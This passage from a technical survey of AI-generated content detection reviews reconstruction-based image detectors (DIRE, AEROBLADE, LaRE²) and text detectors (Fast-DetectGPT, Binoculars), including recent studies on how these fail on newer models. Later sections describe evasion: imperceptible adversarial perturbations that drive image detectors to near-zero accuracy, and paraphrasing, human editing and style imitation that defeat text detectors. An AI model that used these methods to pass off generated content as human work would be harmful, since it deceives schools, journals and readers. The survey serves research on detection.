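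Testing on more generators could not have exposed this mistake, because the difference in format was present throughout the dataset. That difference may also explain why training on StyleGAN images worked so well. Comparing two sets of images with the same origin and a single incidental difference did expose the mistake. A detector of origin should do no better than chance at telling such sets apart. A similar accident occurred in text detection, when a software library's default setting truncated samples that researchers believed were untruncated.

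Ricker and colleagues' finding discredits the published classifiers but not necessarily the idea behind them. DIRE classifiers trained by other researchers worked well on familiar generators but often poorly on others.

### AEROBLADE: encode, decode, compare

AEROBLADE, Ricker and colleagues' detector, leaves out the diffusion process and uses only the autoencoder. To see why this might work, suppose an autoencoder stores only the average of each pair of neighbouring pixels. It stores a pair in a photograph with values 10 and 14 as 12 and reconstructs it as 12 and 12, an error of 2 per pixel. A pair in a generated image came out of the decoder, so its two values are already equal and it returns unchanged. Real autoencoders reconstruct generated images with some error, but usually less than for photographs.

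The score is

Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x))),

where E is the encoder, D the decoder and d a measure of distance. If the source is unknown, AEROBLADE tries several autoencoders and keeps the smallest error. An image counts as generated if this error is below a threshold, and nothing needs training.

For d, Ricker and colleagues chose LPIPS, a learned measure of similarity that feeds both images into a network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal activations. They got the best results from the second of its five layers, which responds to fine detail. Subtracting one image from the other and squaring the pixel differences worked much worse. On images from Stable Diffusion 1.1, the average precision was 0.53 with squared differences and 0.98 with the second layer of LPIPS. Average precision measures the quality of a ranking, and here 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

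The test set had 1,000 photographs from LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, and 1,000 images from each of seven generators. Four were open models: three versions of Stable Diffusion and one of Kandinsky. Ricker and colleagues derived prompts for these models from the photographs so that the content would match. The other three were versions of Midjourney, a commercial service, and their images came from its public Discord server.

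The table shows average precision for four of the seven generators, with each of three autoencoders and with the smallest error of the three:

| Generator | Stable Diffusion 1 autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder | Kandinsky autoencoder | Smallest error | True positive rate at 5% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.991 | 0.722 | 0.552 | 0.978 | 96.3% |
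| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.777 | 0.996 | 0.623 | 0.994 | 99.5% |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.878 | 0.879 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 99.9% |
| Midjourney 5 | 0.933 | 0.998 | 0.882 | 0.997 | 99.3% |

A classifier trained on 400,000 images did slightly better, catching at least 99.9% of images from every generator. But AEROBLADE came close without any training, and it can also suggest which model made an image. For the open models, the matching autoencoder had the smallest error on every image.

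Midjourney's autoencoder is not public. Ricker and colleagues infer that it resembles the one in Stable Diffusion 2, which had the smallest error on at least 99.5% of Midjourney images. This is plausible, but even Kandinsky's autoencoder separated Midjourney images from photographs fairly well. That separation could be partly due to image size, since the Midjourney images were 1,024 pixels wide and the photographs 512, or to content, which was not matched between the two sets.

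Adding back one or two of the 50 diffusion inversion steps hardly changed average precision, and adding more lowered it. For latent diffusion models, the useful signal therefore seems to come mainly from the autoencoder.

### LaRE²: a single noising step

Luo, Du and colleagues (2024), in *LaRE²*, keep the diffusion model but avoid the long trip to noise and back. Their method encodes the image as a latent z, mixes in noise once, and checks how well the network predicts that noise:

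L = ε − ε_θ(√a · z + √(1 − a) · ε, t).

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction. The method squares L at each position of the latent and averages the squares over four draws of noise. The reasoning is that if a whole image is easy to reconstruct, each step of its reconstruction should be easy too. In a check on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images, the error was consistently larger for the real ones.

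The shortcut used by LaRE² is the closest image equivalent of scoring a text by its log-likelihood. In both cases, the detector measures how well a model does the prediction task it was trained on, without generating anything. This made LaRE² eight times faster than DIRE, which took more than two seconds per image.

However, the error alone is weak evidence. Luo and colleagues trained classifiers on images from one version of Stable Diffusion and tested them on eight generators. A classifier that saw only the error was 66% accurate, one that saw only the image was 73% accurate, and the full LaRE² detector, which uses the error to guide its analysis of the image, was 84.5% accurate. On GenImage, a benchmark of about 2.7 million real and generated images, LaRE² averaged 79.1% accuracy and DIRE 67.2% when each detector was trained on one generator at a time and tested on all eight.

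### Simple pictures and predictable prose

A detector using the invented autoencoder above would mistake a photograph of a blank wall for a generated image. The photograph's neighbouring pixels are already equal, so the autoencoder reconstructs it without error. Real detectors have the same weakness. Luo and colleagues found smaller reconstruction errors in smooth backgrounds than in detailed foregrounds.

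Ricker and colleagues examined this by cutting images into patches of 128 × 128 pixels and measuring each patch's complexity by its size after JPEG compression. In photographs, the error rose with complexity. In generated images it rose much less, so the two differed most in detailed areas such as foliage or fur. A low error is therefore good evidence of a decoder in those areas, but weak evidence in a clear sky. Simple generated images, such as logos, are harder to detect, but Ricker and colleagues consider them less harmful than realistic pictures.

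Predictable prose causes the same problem for a likelihood threshold. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars adjust for expected surprise, but AEROBLADE makes no such adjustment and applies the same threshold to simple and complex images. *Déjà VAE* reports that detectors based on reconstruction error flag degraded real photographs as generated, perhaps because degradation removes the detail that an autoencoder would reconstruct poorly.

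Images give stronger evidence than text in one respect, because a language model can produce any sentence that a person might write, but a detailed photograph is very unlikely to match a decoder's output exactly. If a complex image has a low error, its pixels probably passed through a decoder much like the one in the test. The scene may still be real, because a real photograph picks up similar traces when someone encodes and decodes it. Some developers train detectors on such copies instead of on generated images.

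### When the generator and the reconstructing model differ

*Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error for Detecting AI-Generated Images* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports cases that contradict DIRE's premise. When Stable Diffusion 1 reconstructed the images, some pictures from ADM and from BigGAN, an older generator, had larger errors than photographs did.

In their tests, a DIRE classifier trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was at least 99.8% accurate on images from that model, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, a Chinese model, but only 50 to 59% accurate on the other five generators in GenImage. Its AUROC on those five ranged from 0.61 to 0.90, so its scores still partly separated real images from generated ones, but the threshold was poorly placed for them.

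Even two versions of one autoencoder can differ too much to be interchangeable. *Déjà VAE* describes an image from SDXL 1.0, a later Stable Diffusion model, that barely changed when reconstructed with its own decoder but changed three times as much with version 0.9 of the same autoencoder. On Chameleon, a set of images from the web, none of the autoencoders the study tested restored the signal.

Kang and colleagues' remedy is to exaggerate the differences in content. A captioning model describes the image in about six words. The program then adds noise to the latent, stopping halfway to pure noise, and has Stable Diffusion remove the noise with strong guidance from the caption. The semantic-aware reconstruction error is again a difference between pixels:

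SARE(x, x̂) = |x − x̂|,

where x̂ is the caption-guided version. "A dog running in the snow" leaves out the breed, the pose and the background, so a photograph comes back with a noticeably different dog. Kang and colleagues expect a generated image to change less, because its content came from a prompt and a short caption covers most of it.

With this error as an extra input, their detector averaged 93.2% on GenImage, compared with 70.4% for DIRE. On ForenSynths, a benchmark consisting mostly of older kinds of generators, it averaged 71.5%, compared with DIRE's 52.4%. Most of the advantage came from the detector they added the error to, which scored 88.8% and 68.5% without it. The explanation is also uncertain. Captions of about 71 words should have left out much less, yet the gap between real and generated images stayed almost the same. GenImage's generated images came from prompts of the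 form "photo of" plus an object's name, so they may be unusually easy to caption.

Newer generators have not been kind to the original methods. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, measured these accuracies:

| Test images | AEROBLADE | DIRE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DALL·E 3 | 99.4% | 86.2% |
| SDXL | 47.8% | 72.4% |
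| Average of 11 high-resolution sets | 83.5% | 76.4% |
| AIGI-Now, pixel subset | 62.5% | 73.4% |
| AIGI-Now, semantic subset | 61.6% | 81.2% |

AIGI-Now contains images from recent commercial models, including GPT-4o, Nano Banana and several versions of Flux. Its creators processed the images to disturb pixel-level traces, so unfamiliar generators are not the only reason for the low scores. UnivFD, a classifier built on a general-purpose vision model, was still 88% accurate on the pixel subset and 97% on the semantic one.

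The effect of ordinary compression on DIRE is unclear. In Kang and colleagues' tests, mild JPEG compression (quality 90) cut DIRE's average accuracy from 70% to 53%. Yao and colleagues' version kept 98% accuracy at quality 85, but only on images from the generator it was trained on. Because of the earlier mistake, any DIRE result needs a check that the real and generated files were processed the same way.

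### Small deliberate changes

Deliberate attacks can reduce these detectors' accuracy far more than accidental compression does. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, April 2026) tested DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE on images from four generators, with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images for each. When the attacker knew the detector, imperceptible changes to the images reduced its accuracy to nearly 0%, meaning that it passed almost all the altered fakes and flagged almost all the altered photographs.

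Accuracy was still only 49 to 52% when the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator that produced the detector's training data. Here the detectors tended to give every image the same label, which is right half the time on a balanced test set. Such a detector either misses every fake or flags every real photograph as generated.

Jiang and colleagues tried two standard defences. The first adds noise to each image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. Accuracy on attacked images mostly stayed near 50%. The treatment also erased the traces the detectors need, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 63% for DIRE, 51% for LaRE² and 54% for AEROBLADE.

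The second defence trains the detector on altered images, which is possible only for DIRE and LaRE² because AEROBLADE has no training:

| Detector after this training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on altered images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DIRE, four generators | 64 to 86% | 0 to 3% |
| LaRE², Flux | 98% | 90% |
| LaRE², the other three generators | 74 to 76% | 23 to 39% |

The Flux result is the only real success. Jiang and colleagues attribute the general weakness to the small size of reconstruction errors, which a tiny change to the image can overwhelm. In DIRE, the resulting change in the error image was about 90% as large as the original error image.

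Two of AEROBLADE's three authors have since reached a similar conclusion. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) tests three detectors based on autoencoder error, using images from three current generators. Imperceptible changes made generated images pass as real, even after the kinds of degradation common in everyday use. Changes aimed at one detector also worked on the others, which Demchenko and colleagues attribute to the detectors' shared principle.

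## A test on 23 model versions: whether detection carries over to other models

People who submit an essay or a paper rarely name the model they used, so a detector that relies on probabilities usually has to score the text with a surrogate model. Detection then depends on transfer, which means the surrogate has to assign high probabilities to text that another model wrote.

### Why researchers expected transfer

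Bao and colleagues argued that detection should carry over to other models because all language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and so should share patterns in how they write. A model imitates how people write collectively, while each human author writes as an individual, and any model should be able to detect that difference.

Early tests supported this, with some loss of accuracy. In the DetectGPT experiments, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J each scored text from all three models. Detection worked best when a model scored its own text. Averaged over the three source models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better scorers than GPT-J, the largest.

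Fast-DetectGPT lost less than DetectGPT when a surrogate did the scoring. On text from four open models, DetectGPT's mean AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.85 when GPT-Neo replaced the source model as scorer. Fast-DetectGPT fell only from 0.99 to 0.96, with GPT-J supplying the alternative tokens and GPT-Neo scoring them. (GPT-J was also one of the four sources, so this test was not entirely black-box.)

On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.9338 and DetectGPT 0.7225. Both scored lower on GPT-4 than on ChatGPT, with Fast-DetectGPT falling from 0.96 to 0.91 and DetectGPT from 0.82 to 0.62. Plain log-likelihood under GPT-Neo did better than DetectGPT, scoring 0.94 on ChatGPT and 0.82 on GPT-4, so DetectGPT's comparison with reworded variants seems to have transferred badly to these models.

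At a 1% false positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories, though the paper's introduction gives 80% for ChatGPT text. Neither figure is precise, because the test had only about 150 human stories and a 1% rate means one or two false positives.

### Small models as scorers

Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found that small scoring models were better than large ones at detecting text from large source models. They used models with 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters to score Wikipedia passages, stories and machine-written continuations of both. With DetectGPT's curvature score, the 125-million-parameter OPT model had a mean AUROC of 0.92 over all the source models, while the 6.7-billion-parameter version had 0.54. On GPT-4 text, the smaller model had an AUROC of 0.90 and the larger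 one 0.71.

Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that large models are worse detectors because they fit human text well, which raises the scores of human passages, and assign relatively low probability to text from smaller models. A small model predicts human text less well but gives high probability to text from models of its own size or larger. Training time had a similar effect. When they tested copies of the Pythia models saved at different points in training, the finished model was always the worst detector.

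But the small models' advantage on GPT-4 text depended on using the curvature score. With plain log-likelihood, all four sizes of OPT scored 0.94 or 0.95 on GPT-4 text. The small models were still much better on text from small models. On text from the 125-million-parameter OPT, that model scored 0.99 and the largest OPT scored 0.40. These results therefore don't show that a small scorer is best for text from current chatbots, and none of the early studies tested text from a model newer than GPT-4.

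### 4,000 abstracts and 23 versions

In October 2026, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reported a much larger test on newer models. It used 4,000 abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a journal that covers all the sciences, published between 2009 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. Each abstract was rewritten by 23 model versions: 14 from OpenAI, ranging from the GPT-4 of June 2023 to three variants of GPT-5.6; five Qwen models from Alibaba; and four models from Meta, including Muse-Glimmer, an open model released in August 2026.

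To rewrite an abstract, the model first condensed it into bullet points. A second request gave the model those points without the original and asked for a single paragraph that followed the journal's instructions, including a 250-word limit. The findings in each rewrite therefore came from people, but the model wrote the sentences. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, each version's rewrites averaged between 0.90 and 0.95 when compared with their originals, while random pairs of abstracts averaged 0.11.

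Nakajima and Mizuno also converted quotation marks, dashes and subscripts to one plain style in all the texts. Without this step, a detector might have learned to recognise the journal's typesetting, much as the DIRE classifiers learned to recognise JPEG compression.

Nakajima and Mizuno set each detector's threshold so that it flagged only the 50 highest-scoring of 5,000 other PNAS abstracts from the same years, a false positive rate of 1%.

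### What Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught

The study included two detectors based on reconstruction. Fast-DetectGPT used GPT-Neo as its only model, and Binoculars used its standard Falcon pair. Across the 23 versions, Fast-DetectGPT caught a median of 4.3% of the rewrites and Binoculars 2.5%. Here are ten of the versions:

| Source of the rewrites | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
| --- | --- | --- |
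| GPT-4 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 8.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 12.4% | 14.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.2% | 30.3% |
| Muse-Glimmer | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.8% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8 | 7.6% | 3.4% |

Flagging 1% of all texts at random would catch 1% of the rewrites. Binoculars did worse than that for nine of the 23 versions.

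The strict threshold only partly explains the low detection rate. The median AUROC was 0.65 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.67 for Binoculars, so the scores of human and machine abstracts overlapped heavily. If both sets of scores followed normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC in this range would catch about 4% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate, which is close to the observed rate. The median for Fast-DetectGPT is also close to the 0.63 that Kempton and colleagues measured on GPT-5.4 text.

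Newer models were often harder to detect. Binoculars' detection rate fell from 30.3% on Llama 4 Maverick to 0.5% on Muse-Glimmer. But age can't be the whole explanation, because both detectors missed almost all the rewrites by GPT-4, the oldest version in the study. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.91 on GPT-4 text in 2023, so these abstracts or the way the models produced them must also affect detection.

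### Possible reasons for the failure

Nakajima and Mizuno did not test why the two detectors failed, but there are several plausible reasons.

The kind of text may be part of the difficulty. Abstracts are short, which makes average scores noisy. Length alone is unlikely to explain the difficulty, though, since Fast-DetectGPT did well on short news passages in 2023. Formal scientific prose may matter more, because its standard phrases make human writing predictable too. Biomedical answers were already Fast-DetectGPT's weakest category in 2023, with AUROCs of 0.90 for ChatGPT and 0.85 for GPT-4.

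The scoring models, GPT-Neo and Falcon, may also have been trained on some of the human-written PNAS abstracts. Those abstracts would then be unusually predictable to them, as the US Constitution is to Binoculars. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) warn in *SnapJudge*, a study of mathematical papers, that published papers are probably in the training data of language models.

The prompt may be another cause. It gave each model a list of specific findings that the detector was not given. Without that list, the technical terms and numbers in a rewrite are hard for it to predict, which is a milder version of the capybara problem.

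However, the two-stage procedure doesn't seem to make text unusually hard to detect. Huang and colleagues had ten open models process human passages from mathematical papers in several ways, including a similar procedure that used an outline. At a 0.1% false positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT caught 4.8% of the prose passages written from an outline, and Binoculars caught 2.7%. When the models rewrote whole paragraphs directly, the detectors caught only 0.8% and 0.5%, respectively.

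The sampling temperature probably contributed as well. The models ran at 1, which makes text less predictable than the 0.8 that Bao and colleagues used for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The scoring models are old. GPT-Neo came out in 2021 and the Falcon models in 2023. If a new model often uses words to which an old one assigns low probability, the new model's text gets a lower score. The raters in the PNAS study noticed such habits in a sample of 40 abstracts. GPT-5 used more hyphens than the original author in 30 of its 40 rewrites, while Llama 4 Maverick did so in only five.

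Newer scoring models might help, but it isn't clear that the age of the current ones is the main problem, since Tang and colleagues' detector used only Falcon-7B and did well on other recent text. Disrupt-and-Recover might also do better, since it lost little accuracy when the restoring model was not the one that wrote the text, but Nakajima and Mizuno did not include it in their test.

### Classifiers trained on the same abstracts

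The rewrites can be distinguished from human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained classifiers by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on 3,164 of the human abstracts and one rewrite of each. Classifiers trained on rewrites from the version being tested caught a median of 99.9% of new rewrites at the same 1% false positive rate.

Unlike the two reconstruction-based detectors, these classifiers can use any pattern that separates the two sets of examples. Their success shows that the machine abstracts differed consistently from human ones, and that the scores from GPT-Neo and Falcon didn't capture most of those differences.

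The classifiers also did poorly on some new models. To simulate detecting a newly released model, Nakajima and Mizuno trained some classifiers only on earlier versions from the same company. These classifiers caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors in the study, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Classifiers trained on those two versions caught 100% and 97.4%, so neither model was especially hard to detect once examples were available.

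Transfer depended more on a model's generation than on the company that made it. A classifier trained on GPT-4o from November 2024 caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from the same month, but one trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of GPT-5.4's. An up-to-date detector can also miss text from an old model, as classifiers trained on the GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

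### Distance between vocabularies

Nakajima and Mizuno suspected that these failures were connected with changes in word choice. They counted how often each version used each word and compared every pair of versions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

P and Q are the two versions' word frequencies, and M is the average of P and Q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the section on Fast-DetectGPT, computed here with base-2 logarithms. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the versions have no words in common.

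Suppose two models use only the words "show" and "reveal". One uses "show" 60% of the time and the other 20%, so the average is 40%. The two KL terms are 0.117 and 0.132, and the divergence is their average, 0.12.

Across all 253 pairs of versions, the rank correlation between this distance and the classifiers' average detection rate was −0.85, so detection transferred worse between versions with more distant vocabularies. After adjusting for the time between releases, the correlation was −0.79. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabularies were farthest from those of their nearest predecessors.

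Nakajima and Mizuno say this correlation does not establish a cause. But they built a simple detector that considers only which words occur in each sentence, and it failed on the same versions. After training only on earlier versions, it caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. The drop at these two versions also appeared when the models rewrote abstracts directly, without the bullet points.

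The vocabulary results cover only trained classifiers. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars also did very badly on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, which fits the idea that unfamiliar wording lowers their scores. Nobody has measured this relationship for those two detectors, and their failure on GPT-4 would still need another explanation.

### Covering every version at once

An institution could collect rewrites from all the versions and keep its classifiers current. Nakajima and Mizuno tried this in two ways. In one, they ran all 23 classifiers and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught at least 98.6% of the rewrites from every version, but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the classifiers' mistakes had been independent, 23 false positive rates of 1% would have combined to give about 21%, so the mistakes partly overlapped.

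The alternative was to train one classifier on a mixture of all 23 versions. It flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though the training data included that model's output. Giving the classifier many more examples did not help. The best compromise was to run the 23 classifiers with thresholds strict enough that together they flagged about 1% of human abstracts. This still missed 16.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

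Nakajima and Mizuno then tested Pangram, a commercial trained classifier that some conferences and journals use to screen submissions. Version 3.3.2 labelled one of 5,000 human abstracts as AI-generated, a false positive rate of 0.02%. Across 400 rewrites from each model version, the share it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. A rewrite counted as missed only if Pangram called it fully human-written, which is the counting rule most favourable to Pangram.

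The miss rate was not clearly related to a model's release date, but it varied by field. Pangram missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. The company retired this version on September 30, 2026, shortly after the test.

### Other tests from 2026

The PNAS study covers one journal, one language and one kind of text. Its human-written abstracts all went through that journal's editorial process, and writing elsewhere may be more varied. The study includes no models from Google, and it leaves out Anthropic's Claude models because of the company's requirements for using their output. Huang and colleagues fill some of these gaps. They removed a proof or a paragraph from mathematical papers posted on the arXiv preprint server between 2019 and 2021, and had 15 models write the missing passage given the rest of the paper. Five of these were commercial models, including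 Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

They also ran the detectors on four public benchmarks. These were RAID, here limited to text from six chat models, a set of conference peer reviews, MIRAGE, and the test set of EditLens, an open trained classifier. The table shows detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is ten times stricter than in the PNAS study:

| Text | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | EditLens |
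| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAID | 77% | 48% | 85% |
| Peer reviews | 54% | 46% | 96% |
| MIRAGE | 24% | 3% | 99.5% |
| EditLens test set | 19% | 33% | 100% |
| Mathematical papers, prose by the five commercial models | 0.1% | 0.6% | 25% |
| Mathematical papers, proofs by the same models | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

The results on mathematical papers agree with those on PNAS abstracts and show that detection also fails for Claude and Gemini. Some of this failure may come from the format, since extracting text from a PDF garbles the formulas. But the two reconstruction-based detectors did almost as badly on the original LaTeX source, where they caught at most 1.3% of the commercial models' passages.

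On RAID and the peer reviews, by contrast, Binoculars caught most of the machine text, even at the stricter threshold. RAID dates from 2024, so its chat models are older than most of the versions in the PNAS study. A detection rate from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to performance on another. The same is true of EditLens, which caught nearly everything in MIRAGE but none of the proofs.

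These results don't show conclusively how well detection transfers in other languages. In 2023, Fast-DetectGPT did better than trained classifiers on German text, but Bao and colleagues doubted that any single scoring model could cover every language and subject.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

Huang and colleagues added a small test in October 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Each model wrote 100 proofs and 100 prose passages. The test used only trained classifiers, so it gives no direct evidence about Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars or other reconstruction-based detectors.

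Pangram 4, the successor to the version in the PNAS study, labelled 8 to 25% of the passages as AI-generated or mixed, depending on the model and the kind of text. Huang and colleagues' own classifiers read the LaTeX source, the extracted text or an image of the page. With thresholds set for a false positive rate of 0.005%, they caught 20 to 47% of the new models' passages, compared with 75 to 91% of passages from the five earlier commercial models.

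Detection rose considerably, to between 42 and 79%, after Huang and colleagues retrained the classifiers with 269 added passages by GPT-6 Astra and 881 by Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.5% of the training data. The classifiers flagged none of the human passages in this test, before or after retraining.

An earlier experiment had suggested that new models would cause less trouble. Huang and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data, and the image-based classifier's detection rate on that model fell by only 4 points for prose and 7 for proofs. But the training data still included the other 14 models, some of them from the same period or company as the one left out. That makes the test easier than detecting a new generation of models, and the classifiers trained on earlier versions did have more trouble with GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer.

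## Paraphrased and edited text, and the theoretical limits of detection

People often edit a model's text before sharing it, by hand or with another program. These edits can further reduce the accuracy of detectors that already struggle with unaltered text from new models. How much accuracy they lose depends on who or what rewords the text and how much of the original wording remains.

### Why rewording weakens the evidence

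Likelihood and curvature scores depend on exact wording. Suppose a model gave "food" a probability of 60% after "The dog ate the", and a paraphrase replaces "food" with "supper". The meaning barely changes, but the model may have given "supper" a probability of only 1%, so the sentence is no longer at a local peak of the model's probabilities.

The paraphrase usually comes from a language model too, but its wording can be harder for the detector to predict than the original text. The paraphrasing model chooses its words to match the sentence it was given, and the detector never receives that sentence, which makes this a milder form of the capybara problem.

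RAIDAR and Disrupt-and-Recover depend partly on structure, such as word order, and swapping individual words leaves much of it intact. If a chat model rearranges the sentence, the new structure also comes from a model, which may help explain why Disrupt-and-Recover did well on paraphrases. A person who reorganises the sentences could weaken the evidence both methods use.

### Measured losses under paraphrase

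Mitchell and colleagues simulated revision by replacing five-word spans of machine-written news with new text from T5. DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8 even with nearly a quarter of the text replaced. But T5 is a language model, so the replacements were also machine-written, and human edits might lower the AUROC more.

Paraphrasing whole passages had a much larger effect. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 news passages written by GPT-2 and had a small paraphrasing model reword each sentence once. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.598. (The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 0.252.) A trained classifier from OpenAI was less affected. Its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 100% to about 92%.

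The RAID benchmark includes altered copies of its machine texts, some of them paraphrased. These copies make up most of the benchmark, which has about 509,000 machine texts before alteration (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025, *Beyond Easy Wins*) and 6.2 million texts in total (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024, *Beemo*). Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024), in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, tested detectors on the paraphrased research abstracts and film reviews. Binoculars had AUROCs of 0.92 on the abstracts and 0.91 on the reviews, and Fast-DetectGPT had 0.83 and 0.74. These scores are much higher than DetectGPT's 0.598, so the effect of paraphrasing varies with the detector, the paraphraser and the texts.

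Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, compared three kinds of detector. They ran 201 machine texts through a commercial rewriting tool and mixed them with 201 human texts:

| Detector | F1 before | F1 after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 |
| RoBERTa, trained on labelled texts | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Five text statistics, such as average word length | 0.721 | 0.668 |
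| All three combined | 0.806 | 0.672 |

Binoculars' score fell the most. But after paraphrasing, none of the four detectors was clearly better than flagging every text, which would score 0.667. The scores from before paraphrasing seem to come from a much larger test set, so some of each drop may come from the choice of texts.

### Edits by people

The Beemo benchmark contains machine text that people edited. Artemova and colleagues had ten open models answer 2,187 prompts for which human answers already existed. A team of 25 experienced editors then corrected the machine answers and improved their style. The guidelines suggested changing 20 to 40% of each answer, but the average change was about 70%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also edited every answer. The table shows how well three scores separated each kind of text from the human answers, measured by AUROC:

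| Machine text | Binoculars | Log-likelihood (Falcon-7B) | DetectGPT (Falcon-7B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Edited by experts | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Edited by Llama 3.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Edited by GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Expert editing lowered Binoculars' detection performance by 0.23, while editing by a model lowered it by only 0.04 to 0.06. The performance of plain log-likelihood fell less, perhaps partly because the human answers were shorter, averaging 153 tokens compared with 184 for the expert-edited ones, and shorter texts tend to score as more surprising.

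Artemova and colleagues also compared the edited answers with the unedited ones. Binoculars separated expert-edited text from the machine drafts with an AUROC of 0.77, but was worse at separating it from human writing. Model-edited text showed the reverse pattern, with AUROCs of about 0.6 against the drafts and about 0.8 against human writing. The score seems to depend more on whether a person or a model did the final edit than on the source of the first draft.

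### How to label a reworded text

When a model paraphrases a person's essay, the result expresses human ideas in the model's wording. Researchers label such text differently. Sun and colleagues counted machine paraphrases of human text as machine-made in their tests of Disrupt-and-Recover, whereas Rivera Soto and colleagues count them as human. Artemova and colleagues ran their tests with edited machine text labelled both ways.

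Whether flagging a paraphrased human text is an error depends on whether the paraphrase counts as human or machine text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts and then had the human texts paraphrased. Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrases, and three versions of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 7, 15 and 20%. If the paraphrases count as human text, Binoculars' false positive rate rose from 1% to 14%, but if they count as machine text, 14% is its detection rate.

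In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) argues that a detector's accuracy is meaningful only once the label is defined. A text may go from a human draft to a model's revision and back again, and any label of "human" or "AI" comes from a rule that reduces this history to one word. One rule might label a text "AI" if any machine-written words remain, another if the main argument came from a model. A detector can be very accurate under one rule and useless to someone who cares about another. For instance, a school that allows grammar tools needs to know whether a student broke its rules, which it can't determine from the text's resemblance to a model's wording.

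AUROC doesn't show the jump from 1% to 14%, because it doesn't depend on a fixed threshold. Ayoobi and colleagues propose a grade that gives most weight to low false positive rates and falls if those rates vary between conditions. However, they choose the best threshold separately for each condition, so their measure of variation doesn't directly show how a detector with a fixed threshold performs.

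### Imitating a personal style

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, found that imitating an author can reverse a detector's signal, so that human text looks more machine-like than machine text. For their literary test, they trained three open base models further on the works of seven authors, including Jane Austen, Plato and Mark Twain. Each model then continued passages from their first 30 tokens. For the blog test, they gave larger models one to three of a blogger's other posts as examples. They used an earlier benchmark, M4, for ordinary text. These are some of the AUROCs:

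| Text | Source model | Fast-DetectGPT | Log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | ChatGPT | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Blogs | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Blogs | GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Literary | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Literary | Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Literary | Qwen3-4B | 0.09 | 0.09 |

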